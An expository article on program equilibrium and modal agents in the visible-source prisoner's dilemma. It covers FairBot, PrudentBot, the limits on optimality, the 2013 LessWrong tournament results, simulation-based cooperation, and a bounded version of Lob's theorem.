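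Barasz and colleagues quote Binmore's related point that rational players in game theory should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. Otherwise they resemble a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if his opponents had played correctly.

The authors accept two limits to the argument. First, a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly would not be a CooperateBot, and negotiating with it could make sense. Second, a player may care about the opponent's welfare. LaVictoire noted that some beings matter to us although they cannot base their actions on ours. If a player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting such a being, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

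This second limit removes much of the objection about trust. The payoffs are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including any reluctance to betray someone who trusts them. A player with that reluctance would not value exploitation at 3 and mutual cooperation at 2. The cold virus works as an example because hardly anyone cares about its welfare, so it does not show that people should exploit a trusting person.

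A more practical objection is that other programs may base their moves on how a player treats CooperateBot. One commenter described a series of programs that imitate tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's last move. Number 0 is CooperateBot. Each later program works out what its opponent would do against the previous program and makes the same move. PrudentBot defects against number 0, so number 1 defects against PrudentBot, which defects in return, and so on up the series. Against the programs numbered 0 to 10, PrudentBot gets 3 points, all from CooperateBot, while FairBot cooperates with all eleven and gets 22.

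Another commenter suggested defecting against CooperateBot and cooperating with all the others. This loses one point to program 1, which copies the defection, but gets 2 points from each later program, for a total of 20.

The reply was that CooperateBots occur naturally, and that PrudentBot's choice is still right if they are more common than programs that imitate tit-for-tat. Provability logic cannot settle which kind is more common, because that is an empirical question.

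### Whether a population of PrudentBots would last

A commenter also objected to both FairBot and PrudentBot on evolutionary grounds. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 2 points per match, the same as a FairBot, so selection does not remove it. CooperateBots can become common by chance, and DefectBots can then spread by exploiting them. The commenter expected the population to end in mutual defection.

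A population of identical CliqueBots does not have this problem, because they defect against any mutant. The commenter argued that PrudentBots would only delay the decline. A FairBot among PrudentBots also gets 2 points per match, so PrudentBots can drift into FairBots, after which CooperateBots can return.

PrudentBot counteracts this drift. As another commenter pointed out, it does better than FairBot in any population that includes CooperateBots. Suppose a share p of the population are PrudentBots and nearly all the rest are FairBots. A rare CooperateBot averages 2 − 3p points per match, while the others get about 2. Selection therefore works against CooperateBots as long as any PrudentBots remain, but only weakly if there are few of them.

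The commenter also objected that PrudentBot fails to punish most kinds of exploitable program. For example, a program could defect only against opponents whose text is identical to DefectBot's. A DefectBot with one extra space in its code could exploit it. The program would still pass both of PrudentBot's checks and get 2 points per match among PrudentBots, so PrudentBots would not stop such programs from spreading.

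The predicted collapse is less certain. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, a rare DefectBot gets 3 points from each CooperateBot and nothing from FairBots, so it does better than the others only if more than two thirds of the population are CooperateBots.

Mutual defection is not stable either. A FairBot among DefectBots gets 0 points per match, as they do, but it gets 2 whenever it meets another FairBot. FairBots can therefore invade a population of DefectBots, so the end state the commenter predicted is open to the same kind of drift as the population it replaced.

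Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues partly support this. Each population started with random shares of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with a limited proof search, but not PrudentBot. Programs that earned more than the average became more common. Every population reached full cooperation. In most of them, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program, so unconditional cooperators persisted, as the objection predicts, but defectors did not take over. But the simulations had no mutation, so they did not test whether repeated chance changes could make CooperateBots common enough for defectors to spread again.

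## Why no modal agent is best against all others

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and itself. This leaves open whether another program would do better still, and whether any program is best of all.

If every program is allowed to compete, no program is best against all others. For any program X, there is a program Y that defects against exact copies of X and cooperates with everyone else. X gets at most 0 points against Y, while a copy of X with one extra space in its code gets at least 2.

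Economists had found similar limits before the workshops. In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992), Canning studied two players who each choose a move by an algorithm that both know. He showed that a player can act rationally if the games come from a suitable class and the opponents also use rational algorithms, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but no single algorithm is rational on all of them. Barasz and colleagues also cite Luca Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990) as an earlier impossibility result for programs that can read each other's code.

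Program Y works by comparing texts, which modal agents cannot do, so a modal agent might still be best against all other modal agents. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to this, with TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot as their respective examples.

### TrollBot

TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

TB(X) ↔ □X(DB).

CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot. An agent that defects against DefectBot gets at most 0, because PA, if sound, does not prove that the agent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it. This applies to all unexploitable agents, including FairBot and PrudentBot. TrollBot also defects against itself.

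An agent can even exploit TrollBot. The boxed contrarian, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects, cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with the contrarian, while the contrarian defects and gets 3 points. But the contrarian gets −1 against DefectBot because it cooperates there.

Arbital lists three desirable properties for an agent: being unexploitable, cooperating with an opponent whenever mutual cooperation is possible, and exploiting an opponent whenever that is possible. No agent can have all three, because TrollBot cooperates only with agents that DefectBot exploits.

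The same construction works for any two modal agents X and Y that behave differently. Suppose X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against W.

1. Both moves stop changing at some level. Let n be a level by which both have settled.
2. PA+n then proves that X cooperates with W. It does not prove that Y cooperates with W, because that is false and PA+n is sound if PA is.
3. Let Z be the agent that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z cooperates with X and defects against Y.

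Against Z, X gets at least 2 points and Y gets at most 0. The scores are reversed against an agent that instead looks for a proof that its opponent *defects* against W. So whenever two modal agents behave differently, each does better than the other against some opponent.

This applies to PrudentBot and FairBot as well. Against an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot gets 2 points and PrudentBot gets 0. Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is true if the only opponents are the four programs named at the start of this section, but not if they include all modal agents.

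Two obvious definitions of a best agent therefore fail. If a best agent must do at least as well as every other agent against every opponent, none exists. If it is enough that no other agent dominates it, every modal agent qualifies, including CooperateBot and DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues wanted a natural definition that some agents meet and others do not.

### JustBot

JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*:

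JB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot's rule has the same right-hand side, so PA proves that JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. Their code differs in that FairBot has to refer to itself, while JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's code and looks for proofs about that program.

An opponent that can tell FairBot and JustBot apart should cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot. JustBot's move depends only on how the opponent treats FairBot, so defecting against JustBot does not change its move. For example, a program could cooperate only with opponents whose text matches FairBot's exactly. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it and gets the sucker's payoff.

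No modal agent can defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates with it, because modal agents make the same move against any two programs that PA proves behave identically. JustBot cooperates with a modal agent only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, and the agent must then cooperate with JustBot too.

Unlike TrollBot, JustBot gives no modal agent an advantage over another that acts sensibly towards FairBot. Every modal agent earns at most 2 points against JustBot, although the best reply earns 3.

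### WaitFairBot

WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each whole number K. Write □ᴷ for K boxes in a row. The rule is

WFB(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB)).

The first condition is false at levels 0 to K and true from level K+1 on, so WaitFairBot defects against every opponent through level K. The second condition is FairBot's rule with PA+K in place of PA, so it doesn't depend on what the opponent does below level K. From level K+1 on, WaitFairBot cooperates if and only if its opponent cooperated at level K and at every level since.

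For K = 2, the moves are as follows.

| Level | DefectBot, against anyone | WaitFairBot, against CooperateBot | WaitFairBot, against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | D |
| 1 | D | D | D |
| 2 | D | D | D |
| 3 and higher | D | C | D |

If PA is sound, WaitFairBot is unexploitable, so the most an opponent can get against it is 2 points, through mutual cooperation. An ideal agent would get those 2 points for every K and still defect against DefectBot.

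**Theorem.** If a modal agent X defects against DefectBot, then X and WaitFairBot do not cooperate with each other for any sufficiently large K.

X's move against DefectBot eventually settles, so from some level n onward X always defects against it. Let K be any number that is at least n.

1. At levels 0 to K, WaitFairBot defects against every opponent, just as DefectBot does.
2. X's move at level K depends only on what its opponent does at lower levels, against X itself and against the simpler agents in X's rule. WaitFairBot and DefectBot do the same things at those levels, so X makes the same move against both at level K.
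3. X defects against DefectBot at level K, because K is at least n. It therefore defects against WaitFairBot at level K too.
4. WaitFairBot cooperates at a level above K only if X cooperated at level K. X did not, so WaitFairBot defects at every level.

Barasz and colleagues left out their proof because it made the section too long. In a footnote, they sketch an argument for a stronger conclusion, that X also ends up defecting against WaitFairBot, but this is not always true. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot, as it should. WaitFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so PA does not prove that it defects, and the agent cooperates with WaitFairBot. But the agent starts to cooperate only at level K+2, and WaitFairBot defects against it because it defected at level K. The agent gets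 −1, which is worse than mutual defection.

A FairBot that searches for proofs in a stronger theory, PA+m, cooperates with WaitFairBot whenever K is less than m, and it still defects against DefectBot. So for each K, some modal agent handles both opponents correctly, but no single modal agent does so for every K.

In the discussion of LaVictoire's announcement, one reader suggested cooperating by default with very complex programs when the proof search fails. Others replied that someone could then write a deliberately obscure program that defects. Defecting by default also has a drawback, as WaitFairBot shows, because some opponents that are hard to predict would have cooperated.

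Another reader worried that defecting against unpredictable opponents amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter. The reply was that a powerful program can still be easy to predict where it matters. For example, one variant of FairBot alternates between looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates and a proof that the opponent defects, in stronger and stronger theories up to a high limit. Unlike WaitFairBot, which makes every opponent wait, this variant acts as soon as it finds a proof. Ordinary FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with it because they can predict its move without using the strongest theories it might have needed against someone else.

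### Restricting the opponents

Barasz and colleagues thought PrudentBot might be "good enough" against the modal agents a player could expect to meet. These include agents that act without predicting anyone, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that respond sensibly to predictions, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. The researchers did not expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal definition of a natural opponent.

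Excluding opponents that judge an agent by its behaviour in other matches would not be enough. It would remove TrollBot and JustBot, but WaitFairBot would remain because its move depends only on how the other player treats it.

No modal agent can get a positive score against both FairBot and the boxed contrarian, though CooperateBot gets 2 points against FairBot and DefectBot gets 3 against the contrarian. A positive score against both would require PA to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and that it defects against the contrarian. PA cannot prove both about the same modal agent, which is also why PrudentBot needs PA+1.

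An ordinary program could succeed by recognising the two texts, so this limit is specific to modal agents. A definition of natural opponents would have to exclude the contrarian for some other reason, perhaps because it rewards players for defecting against it. That seems reasonable for a prisoner's dilemma, but each such exclusion brings the definition closer to a list of the opponents PrudentBot already handles well.

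### Changing the standard

Another approach keeps all the opponents and changes what counts as doing well. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes two ways to judge an agent. One can ask whether a different agent would have done better in its place, or whether the same agent would have done better by taking a different action.

By the second standard, PrudentBot makes no mistake against TrollBot. TrollBot defects because of what PrudentBot does to DefectBot, and PrudentBot would only lose a point by cooperating with TrollBot. In his announcement, LaVictoire considered this kind of optimality, where an agent might make the right decision in every match even if some opponents punish it for right decisions in other matches.

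JustBot also rules out a modal agent that is best against all others. PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot and gets 2 points, but it would have got 3 by defecting against JustBot while still cooperating with FairBot. Against WaitFairBot with a large K, PrudentBot gets 0, but provably cooperating would have earned it 2.

A weaker standard allows the agent's theory to depend on the problem. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein considers agents that choose the action with the best provable outcome, on problems where the outcome depends only on the action taken. Such an agent does at least as well as any given rival if its theory is strong enough, and PA with a sufficiently strong consistency axiom always suffices. This resembles the match with WaitFairBot, where a large enough m works for each K but no single m works for every K. The theorem does not cover opponents such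 as FairBot, which act on proofs about the agent.

Equilibrium is a weaker condition still, and modal agents do achieve it, as in the example of FairBot and PrudentBot from *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. But it requires only that each program be a best reply to the other, so it doesn't show how well either would do against a different program.

### Agents that reason about all programs

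LaVictoire concluded that modal agents might be too restricted a class for formalizing better decision theories. Their formulas can mention particular opponents and theories but lack quantifiers, which would allow statements about *all* programs or *some* theory. He suggested adding quantifiers but warned that they might create new obstacles.

Barasz and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates with Y if and only if some formal system proves both that Y cooperates with the agent and that Y is unexploitable, assuming another system is consistent. This agent would defect against CooperateBot, though its definition need not mention DefectBot. It could also treat FairBot and JustBot differently even though they make the same moves, because exploitability also depends on opponents' moves and only JustBot is exploitable. If the new agent and FairBot cooperate with each other, PA proves that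 the new agent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with the new agent too. The new agent then defects against JustBot and gets 3 points.

A quantifier over theories deals with WaitFairBot. Let Q be an agent that cooperates if *at least one* of the theories PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on proves that its opponent cooperates. Q defects against DefectBot, since none of these theories proves a falsehood if PA is sound. It cooperates with WaitFairBot for every K:

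1. Suppose PA+K proves that Q cooperates with WaitFairBot.
2. PA+(K+1) can check that proof, and it has the axiom that PA+K is consistent. It therefore proves that both of WaitFairBot's conditions hold, and so that WaitFairBot cooperates.
3. Q finds this proof and cooperates.
4. PA+K can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA+K proves that Q cooperates, then Q cooperates". By Löb's theorem for PA+K, it proves that Q cooperates.

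WaitFairBot finds the proof from step 4 and cooperates as well.

But this creates a new obstacle of the kind LaVictoire expected. The obstacle is a WaitFairBot that uses all the theories PA+n combined into one, and cooperates only if this combined theory is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. No PA+n can prove that the combined theory is consistent, so Q never finds a proof that this WaitFairBot cooperates. Both defect, although CooperateBot would have got 2 points against it.

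Quantifiers do not help with TrollBot at all. It defects against every agent that defects against DefectBot, however sophisticated the agent's reasoning is.

The first open problem listed in the 2014 paper is to find a natural definition of optimality for modal agents. The shorter version by LaVictoire and colleagues leaves out the discussion of optimality. A later commenter on Arbital's entry thought the evidence was against "any deeply useful form of optimality" in these games. The commenter had turned to logical inductors and now saw modal agents mainly as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts.

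## The 2013 LessWrong tournament and cooperation by simulation

In the summer of 2013, LessWrong readers could enter programs in a visible-source prisoner's dilemma tournament. Alex Mennen, who later wrote *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, organized it. The prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. No entry searched for proofs, and the three highest scorers chose their moves at random.

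### The rules

Entrants wrote each program as a single function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. It did not receive its own source code, so an entry that needed it had to be a quine. Programs could use random numbers, clocks and parallel threads, but they could not read or write files. Each program played every other program once, and the one with the highest total score won.

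A program that defected against a cooperator got 3 points, and the cooperator got 0. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1. If a program crashed, ran out of time or returned anything other than cooperate or defect, it scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by tricking an opponent into failing.

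### The results

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, each having played 20 matches. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and posted the average scores. The table gives both sets of results for the leading entries and some of the others.

| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 repeats | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random 80% of the time |
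| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Tossed a coin |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Tossed a coin |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Simulated its opponent, but always defected |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | Simulated its opponent and tried to exploit other simulators |
| itaibn | 34 | 28.42 | Played at random, with disguised code |
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited and defected |
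| So8res (NateBot) | 33 | 32.93 | Simulated its opponent, with many special cases |
| caa | 32 | 31.06 | OBot, described below |
| Devin Bayer | 30 | 28.75 | EBot, described below |
| Three CooperateBots | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each | Always cooperated |
| nshepperd | 25 | 26.55 | Simulated a variant of PrudentBot's rule |
| skepsci | 24 | 24.94 | DBot, described below |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | 20 | 24.24 | Looked for words such as "quine" in its opponent's code |

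The official ranking depended heavily on luck. The three CooperateBots behaved identically, but their scores differed by up to 4 points because some of their opponents played at random. When scores were averaged, the two coin-tossers dropped from second and third place to seventh and sixth, and Quinn rose to first.

Seven of the 21 entries, four random players and three CooperateBots, in effect ignored their opponent. At least eight others ran their opponent's code to predict its move. This method works poorly against a random player, because the player chooses at random again in the actual match. A simulator may therefore cooperate with an opponent that cooperated in the simulation but defects in the match.

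Quinn's program exploited the time limit by waiting nine seconds before defecting against any opponent but CooperateBot. An opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and got 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn's program still got its 1 point, and lowering its rivals' scores improved its chance of winning the prize, which went to the highest scorer. Some readers had complained that awarding a single prize turned the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, in which hurting an opponent is as good as helping oneself.

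Quinn's program gave up 3 points over three matches by cooperating with CooperateBot, but doing so made it look trustworthy. The example entry in the rules cooperated with any opponent that would cooperate with a CooperateBot, and several entrants used similar tests. Quinn's program would pass such a test and then defect in the real match.

Selbram's program was meant to cooperate with other simulators and defect against programs that did not simulate their opponents properly. Selbram had expected many more simulators. In the official run the program defected against every opponent, so its score is a fair estimate of what DefectBot, which nobody entered, would have got. All but two of the programs that cooperated with Selbram's program would always have cooperated with DefectBot as well, and one of those two was Margaret Sy's random player.

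### DBot, OBot and EBot

Duclaux and colleagues transcribed three of the entries for their own study and named them after Mennen's letter labels. All three simulate their opponent against simple programs and base their moves on how it plays against them.

*DBot* runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does. It therefore exploits CooperateBot, but it cooperates with DefectBot and defects against itself. One entrant recalled submitting their program despite thinking "This is not a good sign" when they noticed that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself.

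*OBot* cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with the most exploitable programs and defects against nearly everything else, including itself. This was a reasonable policy in a tournament with few reliable cooperators, and OBot did better than the other two.

*EBot* comes closest to PrudentBot. It defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with any other program that would cooperate with either CooperateBot or a program that copies its opponent's move. EBot defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot and cooperates with itself.

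Unlike PrudentBot, EBot never checks how its opponent treats EBot, so other programs can exploit it, as the example entry from the rules does. That entry defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with it. But the entry defects against EBot because EBot defects against CooperateBot.

FairBot and PrudentBot would also exploit EBot if they had an unlimited proof search and EBot could somehow run them. EBot cooperates with them only because they defect against DefectBot. PA cannot prove that they defect against DefectBot, so it cannot prove that EBot cooperates, and FairBot and PrudentBot defect against EBot. The same argument applies to DBot.

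### What follows for FairBot and PrudentBot

The tournament did not test either program. Before the deadline, a reader pointed out that a proof-based entry would need a theorem prover that could prove facts about itself and its opponent's prover. The entry would also have had to finish within ten seconds.

The closest attempt was nshepperd's program, which replaced PrudentBot's proofs with simulations. It crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code, because of how Scheme looks up names. nshepperd had also removed the DefectBot check, expecting many entrants to test their opponents on CooperateBot and defect against any program that exploited it. After three CooperateBots entered, nshepperd thought removing the check had probably been a mistake.

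The results show how much the value of PrudentBot's extra check depends on the opponents. PrudentBot gets 3 points more than FairBot from three CooperateBots, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place in the averages. Its advantage over DefectBot would have been small, because that advantage comes from opponents that cooperate only in return for cooperation, and few entries managed this.

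One reader thought the more ambitious entrants had spent their effort on outwitting each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. The same reader expected random players to do badly in a second tournament, because they are easy to detect and defect against.

### Later tournaments

Mennen was disappointed with the results and did not want to run another tournament unless he found rules that made effective programs easier to write. One suggestion was to let entrants supply machine-checkable proofs of claims about their own programs, so that opponents would not have to find the proofs themselves.

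In a related LessWrong tournament in 2014, eleven programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma and could simulate each other before making a move. In a 2025 contest, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, entrants described their strategies in a few paragraphs of ordinary language instead of source code, and the other players could see these descriptions. The contest used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum, rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

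### How two simulators can halt

Before the 2013 deadline, a reader called solipsist posted a way to stop two simulators from running each other forever. In 2019 Oesterheld published the same idea as the *ε-grounded FairBot*. When it plays an opponent X, this program does one of two things:

- With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at X.
- Otherwise, it runs X with the ε-grounded FairBot as X's opponent, and makes whatever move X makes.

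Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.1. The first program has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it simulates the second program, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately, and the chain of simulations continues until a program cooperates without simulating. This takes an average of 1/ε = 10 runs, including the first program's own, so the expected depth is nine simulations. The chance of needing more than 50 runs is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the chance that the chain never ends is zero.

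The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran. Both players therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

An ε-grounded FairBot has a small risk of being exploited. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time. A smaller ε reduces this risk but makes the chains longer, with an average of 100 runs when ε = 0.01. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives long running times as a drawback of the method.

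Defecting against the program still does not pay. With the payoffs used for FairBot and PrudentBot above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets an average of

3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

points. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.3 points for DefectBot, 1.15 for a coin-tosser and 2 for a program that always cooperates. Cooperation is the best reply as long as ε is less than 2/3, so two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. Random play did well in 2013, but it would do badly against a field of these programs.

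This argument requires that X cannot distinguish a simulation from the real match. The ε-grounded FairBot ensures this by giving X the same input in both cases, but many simulators in the tournament did not. BloodyShrimp's program checked whether the length of its opponent's code had changed, which happened when a simulator passed on an altered copy of itself. It could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

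Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, but another program can still run it. Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot has the weakness that it always cooperates with CooperateBot.

### Simulators against provers

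Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, and FairBot, which searches for proofs, cooperate with each other, although they were designed separately.

1. PA ⊢ □E → F, which is half of FairBot's rule.
2. PA ⊢ F → E. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move.
3. PA ⊢ □E → E, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem.

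FairBot finds the proof of E and cooperates, so the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates. Proofs in PA can cover the random choice because Oesterheld treats it as an extra input, a string of random bits. The proof has only two cases, depending on whether the bits make the program cooperate outright.

CIMCIC, a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the ε-grounded FairBot, it can prove this without Löb's theorem, because the sentence follows directly from the opponent's code, just as line 2 does.

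PrudentBot is less compatible with the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails PrudentBot's DefectBot check. Oesterheld relaxed the check so that PrudentBot accepts an opponent if PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, this means PrudentBot must accept opponents that defect against DefectBot only 90% of the time. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot defects in 90% of their matches.

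With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, provided ε is at most 2/3. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

### More players and other games

With three players, ε-grounded FairBots may never halt. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow.

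Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent restores halting but can hide who is to blame for a defection. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8 points. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6 points.

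If player 2 defects, it gets 11 points when nobody responds, 8 when only player 1 punishes it, and 5 when player 3 defects as well. Cooperation earns 6 points, so players 1 and 3 must both defect to make player 2's defection unprofitable. But if player 1 simulates player 3 and finds that it defects, player 1 cannot tell whether player 3 is punishing player 2 or defecting unprovoked, so it cannot determine whom to punish.

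Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs get lower counts, so the simulations must end.

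In effect, each program simulates a repeated game and chooses its move based on the history. It can detect and punish whichever player defected first, as well as any program that used private random numbers.

With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the other players could limit that player to. Tennenholtz obtained a slightly wider range with programs that compare texts, but those programs depend on the exact wording of each other's code.

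Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, simulation alone cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Exactly which outcomes it can sustain is an open question.

They proved a similar general theorem that does not require shared random numbers. It applies to games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves. Their three-player game is one of these, so full cooperation is possible in it. The prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above is another, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3, whatever the opponent does.

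## Löb's theorem for programs with a limited proof search

FairBot and PrudentBot, as Barasz and colleagues defined them, cannot run on an ordinary computer, unlike simulators such as the ε-grounded FairBot. With no limit on proof length, a FairBot program would search forever instead of defecting against DefectBot. The 2014 paper avoids this by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates if its formula is true of its opponent's code number, whether or not a program could determine this.

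Barasz and colleagues preferred formulas to programs because theorems about programs that refer to each other require careful bounds on proof length. They called the substitution a "bait-and-switch" and justified it by noting that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. They wrote that, with suitable limits, all their theorems would hold for real programs. Their example FiniteFairBot checks every proof up to some length N and cooperates if one shows that its opponent cooperates. They stated that it cooperates with itself if N is large enough, but they did not work out the proof lengths or give a value for N.

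Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, supplied a detailed proof.

### Why a limit seems to prevent cooperation

Let FairBotₖ be the version of FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k symbols, where k is its proof budget. If k is too small for any useful proof, two copies defect against each other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when k is very large, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to fail, because each copy needs a proof that the other cooperates and nothing in the code makes either copy cooperate first.

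Counting symbols seems to strengthen this argument. One way to prove that FairBotₖ cooperates is to write out its whole run, but FairBotₖ checks an enormous number of texts of up to k symbols, so the record would be far longer than k symbols. Another way is to exhibit the proof that FairBotₖ finds, but a proof that contains another proof is longer than the one inside it. If each copy had to prove that the other will find a proof about the first, and so on, no proof of up to k symbols could contain the whole chain.

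The solution is to prove something about all values of k at once. The programs FairBot₁, FairBot₂, FairBot₃ and so on differ only in one number. Suppose a proof of 10,000 symbols shows that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold. A proof for one particular k then needs only those 10,000 symbols and a little more to insert k. Writing k in binary takes 20 digits for a million and 333 for 10¹⁰⁰, so the budget grows much faster than the proof it must fit. Critch's theorem gives conditions under which such a general proof exists.

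### The theorem and its assumptions

Let T be a proof system, such as a version of PA. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. □ₙP is the sentence "T has a proof of P with at most n symbols". Logarithms are to base 2, so log k is roughly the number of binary digits in k. Critch makes four assumptions about T.

- T can represent every computable function, as PA can.
- T can write the number k with about log k symbols. PA's traditional notation writes 5 as SSSSS0, which takes about k symbols for the number k. In that notation, a sentence about FairBotₖ would already be longer than k, and no proof of it would fit the budget.
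- T allows abbreviations, so a long expression counts in full only once.
- A computable function e limits the cost of checking proofs. If P has a proof of n symbols, then T can prove □ₙP with at most e(n) symbols. T must also prove that this is so.

The last assumption adds proof lengths to the first and third laws of the box. The second law also has a version with lengths, in which a proof of P → Q with a symbols and a proof of P with b symbols combine into a proof of Q with a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant.

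One function *grows faster* than another if, however large a constant multiplies the second, the first eventually exceeds it.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let P(k) be a formula about a number k, and let t(k) be a computable function that grows faster than e(c log k) for every constant c. Suppose T proves that, for every k,

□ₜP(k) → P(k),

where t stands for t(k). Then there is a number k̂ such that T proves P(k) for every k greater than k̂.

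The theorem is called parametric because P depends on the parameter k. It does not apply to a single sentence with a single fixed limit.

### The proof, with lengths

The proof follows the ten-line proof of the ordinary theorem, but it needs two more lengths, r(k) and s(k). r must grow faster than log k, and s must grow faster than e(r) but more slowly than t. The condition on t ensures that such r and s exist. For example, if t(k) = k and e(n) is proportional to n, r can be the cube root of k and s can be r squared.

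1. By a version of the diagonal lemma with a variable, there is a formula S(k) for which T proves that, for every k, S(k) ↔ (□ᵣS(k) → P(k)). The length of this proof does not depend on k.
2. Inserting a particular k gives a proof of the equivalence for that k. Its length is at most a constant times log k.
3. Suppose that □ᵣS(k) is true, so S(k) has a proof of at most r symbols. Together with step 2, this yields a proof of □ᵣS(k) → P(k) whose length is r plus a constant times log k.
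4. On the same supposition, T can check the proof of S(k). It therefore proves □ᵣS(k) with at most e(r) symbols, which is less than s when k is large.
5. Steps 3 and 4 combine into a proof of P(k). Its length is at most r + s plus a constant times log k, which is less than t when k is large. So □ₜP(k) is true.
6. By the theorem's assumption, P(k) follows.
7. T can carry out steps 3 to 6 for all large k together. It therefore proves □ᵣS(k) → P(k) for every large k, and this is equivalent to S(k). The length of this proof also does not depend on k.
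8. Inserting a particular k gives a proof of S(k) whose length is at most a constant times log k. This is less than r when k is large, so □ᵣS(k) is true, and T can prove this for all large k together.
9. From steps 7 and 8, T proves P(k) for every k above some threshold k̂.

A proof about a proof becomes longer in step 4, but it still fits within t because r can be tiny compared with k.

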